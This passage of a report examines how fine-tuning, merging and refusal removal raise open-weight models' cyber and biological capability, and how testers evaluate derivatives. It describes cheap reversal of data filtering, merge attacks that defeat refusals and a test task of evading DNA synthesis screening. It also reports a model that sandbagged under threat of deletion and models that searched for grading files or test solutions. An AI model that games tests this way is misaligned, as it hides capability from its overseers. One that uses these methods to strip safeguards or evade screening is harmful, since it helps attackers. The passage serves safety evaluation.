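| Qwen3.5, 397B (*CyberFactory*) | 29.6% | 58.1% | 28.5 | 40% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 54.5% | 63.2% | 8.7 | 19% |

The strongest starting model gained the least, even after accounting for the fact that it had fewer tasks left to solve. The 397B result comes from a different set-up with a one-hour limit per task, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

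The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the training. The newer 27B model scored 54.5% before any cyber training, higher than the older 122B model scored after it. In the same set-up, the unmodified open-weight models DeepSeek-V4 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 70.7%, 80.6% and 82.9%, all higher than any of the team's three fine-tunes.

Small models are still attractive because people can run them on their own equipment. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) concludes that open-weight models of about 27 billion parameters are already useful for reproducing vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning could matter most to people limited to models of that size.

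It is less clear how much of the improvement was new knowledge. In the local-model study, almost every run identified the vulnerable function and the missing check. Runs usually failed later, when the model had to build the exact input that would trigger the fault. Li and colleagues found a change at the same stage when they compared the 35B model on 200 tasks before and after training. The share of tasks on which it submitted more than one attempt fell from 24.5% to 3.5%, and they concluded that it had become better at constructing a well-aimed input before submitting it. If they are right, training did make the model more capable, but more by improving how it carried out the task than by adding knowledge.

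Written instructions can supply some of the same method. *CyberFactory* describes giving GLM-5.2 a guide to vulnerability analysis without changing its weights. The model solved 46.5% of tasks in 15 minutes with the guide and 43.3% in an hour without it. The share of runs that included an exploration stage rose from 3.8% to 99.9%. Some apparent new capability in a fine-tuned model may therefore only be better elicitation.

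After this training, none of Li and colleagues' three models reached either of the top two levels of ExploitBench, which grades progress from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of a program. The team then trained another Qwen model, with 125 billion parameters, specifically on writing exploits. It showed 19.1% of the measured exploit skills, up from 13.0%, but didn't reach the top two levels either.

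Some fine-tuning makes a model worse at security work. Li and colleagues compared a 35B Qwen model with two coding-oriented derivatives on a university set of capture-the-flag challenges. The original model solved 19.7% of them, one derivative solved 23.4%, and the other solved only 4.8%. A downloader can therefore learn little about a model's hacking ability from a description such as "improved for coding".

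### Restoring what a developer filtered out

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. If that works, the base model really is less capable. But a fine-tuner who has the missing material can teach it to the model, and a test of the base model would then badly underestimate what the derivative can do.

Light filtering of training data may make little difference. OpenAI reduced several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found that gpt-oss had no clear deficit in biology.

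In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a much stricter approach. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, and their general knowledge was unaffected.

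The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models twice on about 24,000 biology documents, for a total of 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on an H200 chip, which costs roughly $50. They estimated that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues present the same run as one that the filtering withstood, so a full recovery could cost more. Even at ten times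 the price, a small company or a determined individual could afford it.

Users can also get around the filter without training the model, by putting a passage that contains the answer into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use such a passage about as well as ordinary ones. They note that this may give a person limited extra help, since anyone with the same search tool could find the passage. None of the safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

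The evidence is worse for specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues tested how easily fine-tuning could reverse this, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025).

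Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on related viruses while holding out one species. After less than 45 minutes of H100 time, the model predicted the held-out species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. Transfer to more distantly related viruses was much weaker. When the researchers held out a whole genus, a broader group of species, the error measure fell by about 20% in one family of viruses and did not fall significantly in another.

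In a second test, Evo 2 ranked mutations in human viruses by their effects. Its rankings initially had almost no relation to laboratory results, with an average correlation of 0.034, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After 28.9 H100-hours of further training, the correlation was 0.164, close to that of a comparable model trained without the filter. But the researchers got 0.159 from the original Evo 2 by fitting a simple formula to its internal signals. Much of this ability was apparently already in the model, but the usual testing method hadn't revealed it. The researchers add that even the improved correlations are modest, and that their results don't show Evo 2 to be a real-world threat.

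Black and colleagues also partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities using 110 viral sequences, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI notes that this kind of work has historically taken time and skill. The price of renting chips does not account for that time and skill.

Neither experiment could show how good Evo 2 would have been without filtering, because no unfiltered version exists. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training their own protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering had a larger effect on the bigger models. Increasing model size improved predictions of the effects of viral mutations only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, compared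 with 99% as much for other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then closed the gap. For the largest model, restoring its general ability to model viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, or $47 to $79. Restoring its predictions about mutations took less than a third as much compute. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, though the researchers note that most protein data is public.

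Training on harmless data also restored some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation with viral measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate group of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. A laboratory working on enzymes could therefore partly undo the safeguard without using viral data.

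These results are limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, used a single model design, and tested understanding of viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. Most biological models also have no filter to undo. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of the biological models that are not language models.

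### What merging can pass on

A merge can draw on training that other people have already done. The common method described earlier, which adds weight differences to a base model, works like this for two derivatives, A and B:

merged weights = base weights + a × (A's weights − base weights) + b × (B's weights − base weights)

The numbers a and b scale the weight changes in derivatives A and B. Suppose a model has two weights, 2.0 and 5.0. Fine-tuning changed them to 2.6 and 5.0 in A, and to 2.0 and 4.0 in B, so the weight differences are (0.6, 0) and (0, −1.0). If a and b are both 1, the merged weights are 2.6 and 4.0, which keeps both changes in full. If both are 0.5, the merged weights are 2.3 and 4.5, the average of A and B.

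In this example the two changes affect different weights. If B's training had also lowered the first weight by 0.6, adding the differences would have cancelled A's change. Real derivatives have billions of weights with many overlapping changes, so nobody can tell from the formula whether a merge will keep the skills of both parents.

The numbers can also be negative. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting the weight difference produced by safety training can recover a version of the model without that training. This is another way to remove refusals, but subtracting too much often damages the model's fluency and its performance on other tasks.

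Most research on the safety of merges concerns willingness too. Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning in a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Later results depend heavily on which models are merged. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports tests of all ten pairings of five models, each fine-tuned for a different task from a base model with safety training. The merged models answered almost none of a standard set of harmful requests, so merging alone did not remove their refusals.

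Merging can give a very different result if someone deliberately prepares the parent models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that makes small changes to models so that they still refuse harmful requests on their own but comply once merged. In experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models answered up to 85.4% of such requests. Testing each parent separately would have missed the problem, although these results don't suggest that ordinary merges behave this way by accident.

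Only one of these lines of work measures hazardous knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending chat models with their versions from before chat training, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, were roughly flat. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they stayed between 60% and 62%, even though a measure of safety against toxic language got worse as the share of the earlier version increased.

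A flat score is to be expected, because the two parents had learned much the same facts. The paper also argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since anyone could already download the less safe parent. That argument doesn't apply to a merge of two specialists. One parent might know virology and the other might be good at planning long laboratory projects. A merge that kept both skills could be more useful to an attacker than either parent, though merging could equally produce a model worse than both.

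Nobody appears to have published a measurement of dangerous capability in a merge of that kind. Tse and colleagues include merging, compression and distillation among the changes that a developer's worst-case analysis should cover. There is direct evidence for distillation, though. In the chemical-weapons study described earlier, Kaunismaa and colleagues improved open-weight models' answers by training them on a stronger model's harmless outputs.

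### Where a real gain is most likely

Further training adds the most dangerous capability when it supplies something the base model lacks. For a model trained on filtered data, that is the data that was removed. For an older or smaller general model, it may be practice at long technical tasks, as with the Qwen model whose CyberGym score rose from 10% to 51%. OpenAI had little of either to add to gpt-oss, because it had already trained the model extensively and filtered its biology data only lightly.

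How much further training adds also depends on the subject. A fine-tuner working on cyber tasks can generate new training examples and have a program check them. A model of proteins or genomes can be trained directly on public sequences. Practical laboratory skill is harder to teach, because checking whether a suggested fix works may require an expert or an experiment. That may be one reason the fine-tuned gpt-oss still lagged behind experts on protocols.

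A large gain doesn't by itself make a derivative dangerous. The Qwen model that gained 41.5 points still scored more than 30 points below an unmodified Kimi K3. A much smaller gain could be more serious in a model already close to a hazard threshold, or in a small model that far more people can run. None of the experiments above measured what specialised cyber training would add to the strongest open-weight models of late 2026.

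The biotechnology team's forty thousand papers contain roughly as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. If the base model had already learned from similar papers, it would probably improve only modestly, with some of the gain due to weaker refusals. If the developer had filtered virology out of the training data and many of the team's papers covered it, the team could have restored part of a dangerous capability for about the price of a laboratory textbook. The team couldn't tell which had happened by asking the model questions about its own assays.

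## How is a modified model tested for dangerous capability?

Suppose a biosecurity institute tests the biotechnology team's derivative. Unlike the team, the institute has expert staff and access to the hardest test questions. It also downloads the base model so it can run both models under the same conditions.

### Choosing the harm and the skills

The institute first has to decide which harm to test for. CSIS recommends that testers specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the obstacle that the model weakens, and the physical constraints that would remain. The institute picks a novice with a biology degree who wants to recover a known virus from its genetic material. This person can read published papers and buy ordinary equipment, but doesn't know what to do when an experiment fails, so troubleshooting is a bottleneck. The design of DNA fragments is another,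 because later steps can't work if the fragments are wrong.

The institute then looks for tasks that use those skills. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends covering successive steps on a path to harm. If a derivative improves at one step but still fails at the next, the novice may be no closer to the virus. An average score over assorted biology questions would hide that. For a derivative trained on security research, the institute would pick a different actor and use hacking tasks.

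### What the main tests measure

WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, is the easiest option to run because it needs little computing and no expert graders. However, a model can do well on it mostly through recall.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to what the novice needs. In ProtocolQA, a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI uses a version with short written answers and a pass mark of 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write out protocols they had used themselves and that don't appear online. The scientists introduced an error into each protocol and described what went wrong, and the model has to work out why. Wallace and colleagues used 52 questions, one per protocol, and had 12 PhD scientists answer them for comparison.

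The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on practical virology, many with images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public tests that AI companies use most often for biological risk. Each question gives several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Six statements allow 64 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists average about 22% on questions in their own specialties.

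Capture-the-flag challenges test individual hacking skills, and cyber ranges test whether a model can combine them. In one of OpenAI's ranges, the model has to exploit several weaknesses as it moves between a mock online shop's machines.

Human uplift studies measure what people achieve with a model's help. Researchers set two groups the same task, giving one group the model and the other only the internet or a different model. These studies are slow and expensive, so few modified models will go through one.

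### Which tests are now too easy

By late 2026 many of these tests were too easy for the strongest models. The table's figures for open-weight models come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam, a new 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, with twelve others. The figures for closed models come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

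| Test | Human score | Recent result | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | None given; guessing gets 25% | 59% to 78% across 13 open models | Some, but mostly tests recall |
| VCT | 21.6% | About 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, but far above experts |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Expert median below 31% | 48% to 61% across 13 open models | Yes, but all beat experts |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | Expert mean 33% | 11 of 13 open models solved all ten tasks within three attempts | Almost none |
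| 50 private capture-the-flag challenges | None given | Best open models solved 31 | Only on harder challenges |
| ExploitBench | None given | 100% for GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range | None given | Solved by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Little for the strongest models |

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, and it can't detect further improvement. The VCT isn't saturated, so it can still detect a change between a base model and a derivative, but scoring higher than an expert no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. Tests that are too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra may still be suitable for a derivative small enough to run on a laptop.

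Developers still use the older troubleshooting tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life-science model released in October, includes ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology troubleshooting test. Newer biology tests involve longer tasks. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, a model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model runs several weeks of laboratory work without human guidance. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what score on this simulation would be concerning.

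Cybersecurity testers are moving from puzzles to real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. AISI built Zero Energy as a company network that had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted way in.

### Taking refusals out of the result

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how completely refusals can hide an ability. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with the same weights but different safeguards. The "railfree" version had no biological safeguards. Another had its external filters switched off but could still refuse, and others had the full protections that the public would get.

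One task was to design DNA orders that would get past the screening used by synthesis companies. The fully protected versions refused every time, while the railfree version never refused and scored 69.8%. If SecureBio had tested only the public versions, it would have learned that the safeguards worked on this task but not how well the model could do it.

At first, the version without external filters refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Yet the four pre-release versions that SecureBio compared on the VCT all scored between about 59% and 62%.

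Nobody will supply the institute with a copy of a third party's derivative without guardrails, so it has to make one. It removes refusals from the base model and the derivative by the same method, then tests both with harmless questions to check that the edit hasn't damaged either model.

Someone also has to read the answers, because an automatic count of refusals can be too low or too high. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a high-risk sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which doesn't look like a refusal. In SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-5.5, the model often refused a task and then submitted a partly correct answer.

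Another approach is to leave refused questions out of the average. This works well only when there are few of them. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on a test of rare biological expertise, and leaving those out raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. But Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its corrected score depends on the small share of questions it answered, which may not be typical of the whole test.

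### Tools, retries and grading

The institute now has to decide how much help to give the models, because too little can make a dangerous derivative look harmless. Reflection AI ran its capture-the-flag challenges with its own general-purpose software, which it hadn't tuned for security work, and acknowledges that better software could raise Beam's score significantly.

Retries can matter just as much. Beam averaged 27.9% on a task that involved evading DNA screening, but scored 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each problem. Which figure is more realistic depends on the user. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and keep the successful attempt. A novice biologist may be unable to tell which of three plans is good, so the average is closer to what they would get. Taking the most common of many answers doesn't necessarily solve this. Wallace and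 colleagues found that it didn't improve scores on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

Feedback from the real world can also help a model succeed. Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A human assistant ran each program, returned any error messages and let the model fix the code. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The model had succeeded less often in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work.

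To guard against weak elicitation, the institute tries different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts on practice questions until extra effort stops raising the scores. It does this separately for the base model and the derivative, with equal effort on each, because a prompt that suits one may not suit the other. The result is still a lower bound on the model's capability. If the derivative scores just under a hazard threshold, the institute can also run a worst-case fine-tuning test on it.

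Grading also creates errors. Reflection AI told models to give their answers after a marker that included a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the grading software would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't corrected for it. Fine-tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so a derivative can appear to lose ability for the same reason. Scores also depend on how testers count unfinished attempts. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts at DNA fragment design, or 82%. Another two attempts ran out of time, and counting them as failures would lower the score to 77%.

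Programs can check whether a model found a hidden string or selected the right statements. For long written answers, an expert or another AI model must compare the answer with a marking guide. Reflection AI used the majority verdict of three models to grade these answers.

### Four comparisons that give a score meaning

Comparing a fine-tuned model's score with its base model's score on the same test shows what the fine-tuning changed. If the fine-tuned model gets 50% on TroubleshootingBench and the base model got 40%, the fine-tuning may have added ten percentage points. If the base model also got 50%, the fine-tuning made no measurable difference on this test, even if the fine-tuned model's answers look alarming.

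Comparing a derivative with the best other open-weight model shows how much it adds to what people can already download. On the text-only part of a newer version of the VCT, Beam scored 52.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, so an attacker who could run GLM-5.2 would gain little on this measure by switching to Beam. Reflection AI relied heavily on such comparisons when it rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But all 13 models in its comparison beat the expert reference score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so a model that is no more capable than the others could still be dangerous.

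Human experts provide a more stable reference, though evaluators define an expert score differently. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile for ProtocolQA, while SecureBio's figure for the pathogen test is for the median expert answering questions in their own field. Beating experts on a written test also doesn't make a model as useful as an expert. A virologist who scores 22% on the VCT can still handle cells and notice when a culture looks wrong.

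The most important and most difficult comparison is with the hazard threshold, because no test score corresponds exactly to "meaningful assistance" for a novice. Evaluators can instead compare the derivative with models that developers have already classified, but those classifications are inconsistent. According to *BioTIER* (2026), OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with some precautionary safeguards. SecureBio found that both models outscored every expert who took the VCT.

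### Is a ten-point gain real?

On 52 questions, 40% is about 21 correct answers and 50% is 26. A difference of five questions could easily be luck. If the two models had answered separate sets of 52 questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 52 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.097

The standard error is 9.7 percentage points, about the same size as the ten-point gain. Researchers usually want a gain of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

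The institute can also work out how many questions it would need. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a true rise from 40% to 50%. Those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

questions per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385

Few expert-written tests are that long. The institute can use far fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones, because a question that is hard for the base model is usually hard for the derivative too. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then show a change. Suppose the derivative gets 8 questions right that the base model got wrong, and gets 3 wrong that the base model got right. If the fine-tuning had made no real difference, each of these 11 questions would be like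 a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about 23% of the time, so the result is still inconclusive. If the derivative instead gained 15% of the questions and lost 5%, about 150 shared questions would be enough for 80% power, compared with 385 separate ones for each model.

TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions may be too few, because there are three for each of its 52 protocols and questions about the same protocol are related. A model that knows the technique may get all three right, so the set provides less information than 156 unrelated questions would. Running the same questions several times, as Reflection AI does, averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add topics to the test.

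Testing many derivatives also produces false alarms. In a two-sided test with a 5% error rate, a hundred derivatives with no change in ability would produce two or three apparent gains by chance. The institute should therefore retest any derivative that stands out, using new questions.

### When the derivative has seen the questions

A derivative can also gain ten points because its makers trained it on the test questions. Anyone can download the WMDP questions, and people have good reasons to train on them. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on them, and on part of LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, when they tried to make the model dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this contamination inflates a model's apparent capability. Comparing the derivative with its base model doesn't correct for this, because the base model may never have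 seen the questions.

The remedy is to use questions the derivative can't have seen. Irregular keeps its capture-the-flag challenges private. To address concerns about contamination, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used a new exploit test built from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All the flaws had become public between June and August 2026. If the biotechnology team's derivative gains ten points on public questions but none on fresh ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorised answers.

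Models can also find answers during a test. Wallace and colleagues gave models web access but blocked sites that contained the protocols or solutions. Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain grading instructions, though it found nothing useful. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to CSIS, OpenAI's models were looking for solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Testers therefore need to isolate the model and read the record of what it did.

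### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model may also score lower on a test than it could, which evaluators call sandbagging. This could happen if the model detects that it is being tested and predicts that a high score would have bad consequences. Someone could also hide a dangerous derivative by training it to answer virology questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

Reflection AI tested whether models would deliberately answer wrongly to hide what they knew. It told them they would be deleted if they had advanced knowledge, then compared their answers with those they gave without the warning. Beam sometimes hid its knowledge this way, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so too rarely to measure. A second model monitoring Beam's output detected the behavior with high accuracy. Monitoring works less well if a model doesn't write down its reasons, and Reflection AI cautions that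 a model can know it is being tested without saying so.

With open weights, the institute can check for hidden abilities by looking for suspicious patterns, such as a derivative that does well in general biology but worse than its base model on virology alone. It can also train both models briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If a few examples raise the derivative's virology score sharply but hardly change the base model's, the derivative probably had the ability already. This training may not reveal an ability that only a well-hidden secret phrase unlocks, so a low score from an untrusted uploader's model deserves less confidence than a high one.

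### Skills that written tests miss

A derivative might pass every written test and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. In the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier, access to AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' success, which seemed to support this view. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found a more complicated explanation.

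One task was to assemble a piece of DNA from fragments. Of the 77 people with AI access, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right ones. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%. Many people failed earlier, at a step that requires only a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

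Written and computer-based tests are therefore more relevant to laboratory success than the trial first suggested, provided they cover the steps where people fail. But only a study with people can show whether a novice would follow the advice correctly.

Such a study needs enough participants to be informative. Reflection AI gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, and asked them to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The average scores were 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The study is too small to support that conclusion, and it had no group working without AI. Beam refuses about 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, so the Beam group's low average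 may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability.

### Reaching a decision

The institute should set its decision rule before it sees the results, so that it can't adjust the standard to fit them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes one for uplift studies. A result counts as serious only if it is statistically significant and the difference exceeds 10% of the measure's range. The second condition excludes trivial differences that are significant only because the study is very large. But a fixed 10% could be too lenient for a derivative, because a base model just under the threshold for dangerous capability needs only a small gain to cross it.

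On the 52 shared questions, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 22. If even a 22-point gain would leave the derivative well below the threshold, the institute can stop testing. If the base model was already above the threshold, the institute should treat the derivative as dangerous whether or not it improved. Otherwise, the institute needs more questions that neither model has seen. If it can't get them, it can treat the derivative as having crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, or record the result as unknown. It shouldn't report that the derivative is safe just because the gain wasn't statistically significant.

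## Can tests before release stand in for tests of every derivative?

The institute's test of one derivative took expert staff, unpublished questions and equal effort on two models. Nobody could repeat that for every derivative on Hugging Face. Public repositories hold millions of models, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, notes that many are fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies of a fairly small number of base releases. It would take much less work to test each base model once, before release, and infer from the result how dangerous any derivative could become.

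Suppose evaluators know how capable a base model is without its refusals, and also the most that anyone could add by modifying it. If the total is below the hazard threshold, no derivative can cross it:

base capability + largest possible gain < hazard threshold

Headroom is the distance from the base model's capability to the threshold. Tests before release can stand in for tests of every derivative when the largest possible capability gain is smaller than the headroom.

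On a hypothetical virology test, a score of 60% marks the threshold. A base model with its refusals removed scores 40%, 20 points below the threshold. If the best combination of fine-tuning, merging and tools could add 12 points, the most capable derivative would reach 52%, and derivatives wouldn't need their own tests. If it could add 25 points, some derivative might cross the threshold, but the base model's score wouldn't show which one.

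*MAIAM* objects that evaluations don't transfer to derivatives. A model can pass tests that some of its derivatives would fail, and the difference grows with each generation. This is a good objection to testing a model only as released. The headroom argument avoids it if evaluators instead estimate how dangerous the worst derivative could be, including one that combines several people's work over several generations.

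The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.ai, has a similar rule. It reserves full release for models whose risk would remain acceptable even if someone removed their refusals or fine-tuned them for harm.

### Estimating each term

The base model's capability is the easiest term to measure, but any score is only a lower bound on it. If better prompts would have raised the 40% score to 46%, the true headroom is 14 points, not 20.

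The threshold is harder to express as a test score. Each route to harm also needs its own inequality, because a model can have plenty of headroom in cyber operations and none in virology, and averaging the two would hide that.

The largest possible capability gain depends on who modifies the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Ordinary users who can't fine-tune a model can still download one that a better-equipped group has modified and published. Evaluators should therefore plan for the most capable group that might share its work.

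Developers often don't say which kind of adversary they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that they specify the adversary's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Otherwise, two developers could both report that fine-tuning produced no dangerous gain, even though one assumed the adversary was a hobbyist and the other assumed a funded laboratory.

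The gain also depends on the base model. If its developer filtered virology out of the training data, evaluators need to reintroduce that material in their own test before they treat a low score as a safety margin.

Tests supply lower limits on capability and gain, but the inequality needs upper limits. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If evaluators fine-tune the hypothetical model and reach 65%, they have shown that a derivative can cross the threshold. A result of 47% shows only that their own attempt fell 13 points short. That margin has to cover any gains they missed, including those from better data, more skilled attackers and methods that don't exist yet.

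### Why evaluators tamper with the weights

Evaluators who only write prompts will usually miss more than evaluators who modify the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches by trying to recover hazardous knowledge from models that had been through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove that knowledge. Five of their attacks changed only the model's input, and six changed its weights or its internal signals as it ran.

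Fine-tuning reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Someone who tested a model treated with one of these methods using prompts alone might have found very little hazardous knowledge and concluded that the model had a safety margin, which a few minutes of training would remove.

The success of the tampering attacks also predicted how well prompt-based attacks would work, including attacks that were not used to make the prediction. These predictions tended to err on the side of caution. They are useful because nobody can try every possible prompt. If a model resists tampering, an evaluator has some reason to expect it to resist prompts nobody has thought of.

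Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour. That is reasonable when users can only write prompts, but for someone with better data or more computing power than the evaluators, the result is still a lower bound. The unlearning experiments also measured how easily suppressed knowledge comes back, not how much new skill someone could train into a model.

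Tampering tests have no standard method. Casper and colleagues explain that results can change with the learning rate, the number of training steps and especially the choice of training data, and that trying every combination would cost too much. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards against fine-tuning, and much less against merging, compression or distillation. *TamperBench* (2026), a project to standardise such tests, found that studies differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

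### What METR could check

OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the best-documented attempt to estimate the largest possible gain, partly because outsiders reviewed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an account of its review in October 2025. Its staff read a description of the training data and tasks, an early draft of OpenAI's paper, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. They then met the researchers and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

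Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests how well models find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

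OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table lists eight. The reviewers judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI only partly addressed it. OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI estimated the left side of the inequality, but not the thresholds it compared that estimate with.

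The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve their post. They say their conclusions didn't change, but at OpenAI's request they removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. They didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

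The review also left out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model, perhaps raising its dangerous capability by accident, and then publishes the weights. If the biotechnology team had started from gpt-oss and trained it on a much larger scale, neither OpenAI's test nor the review would have covered the result.

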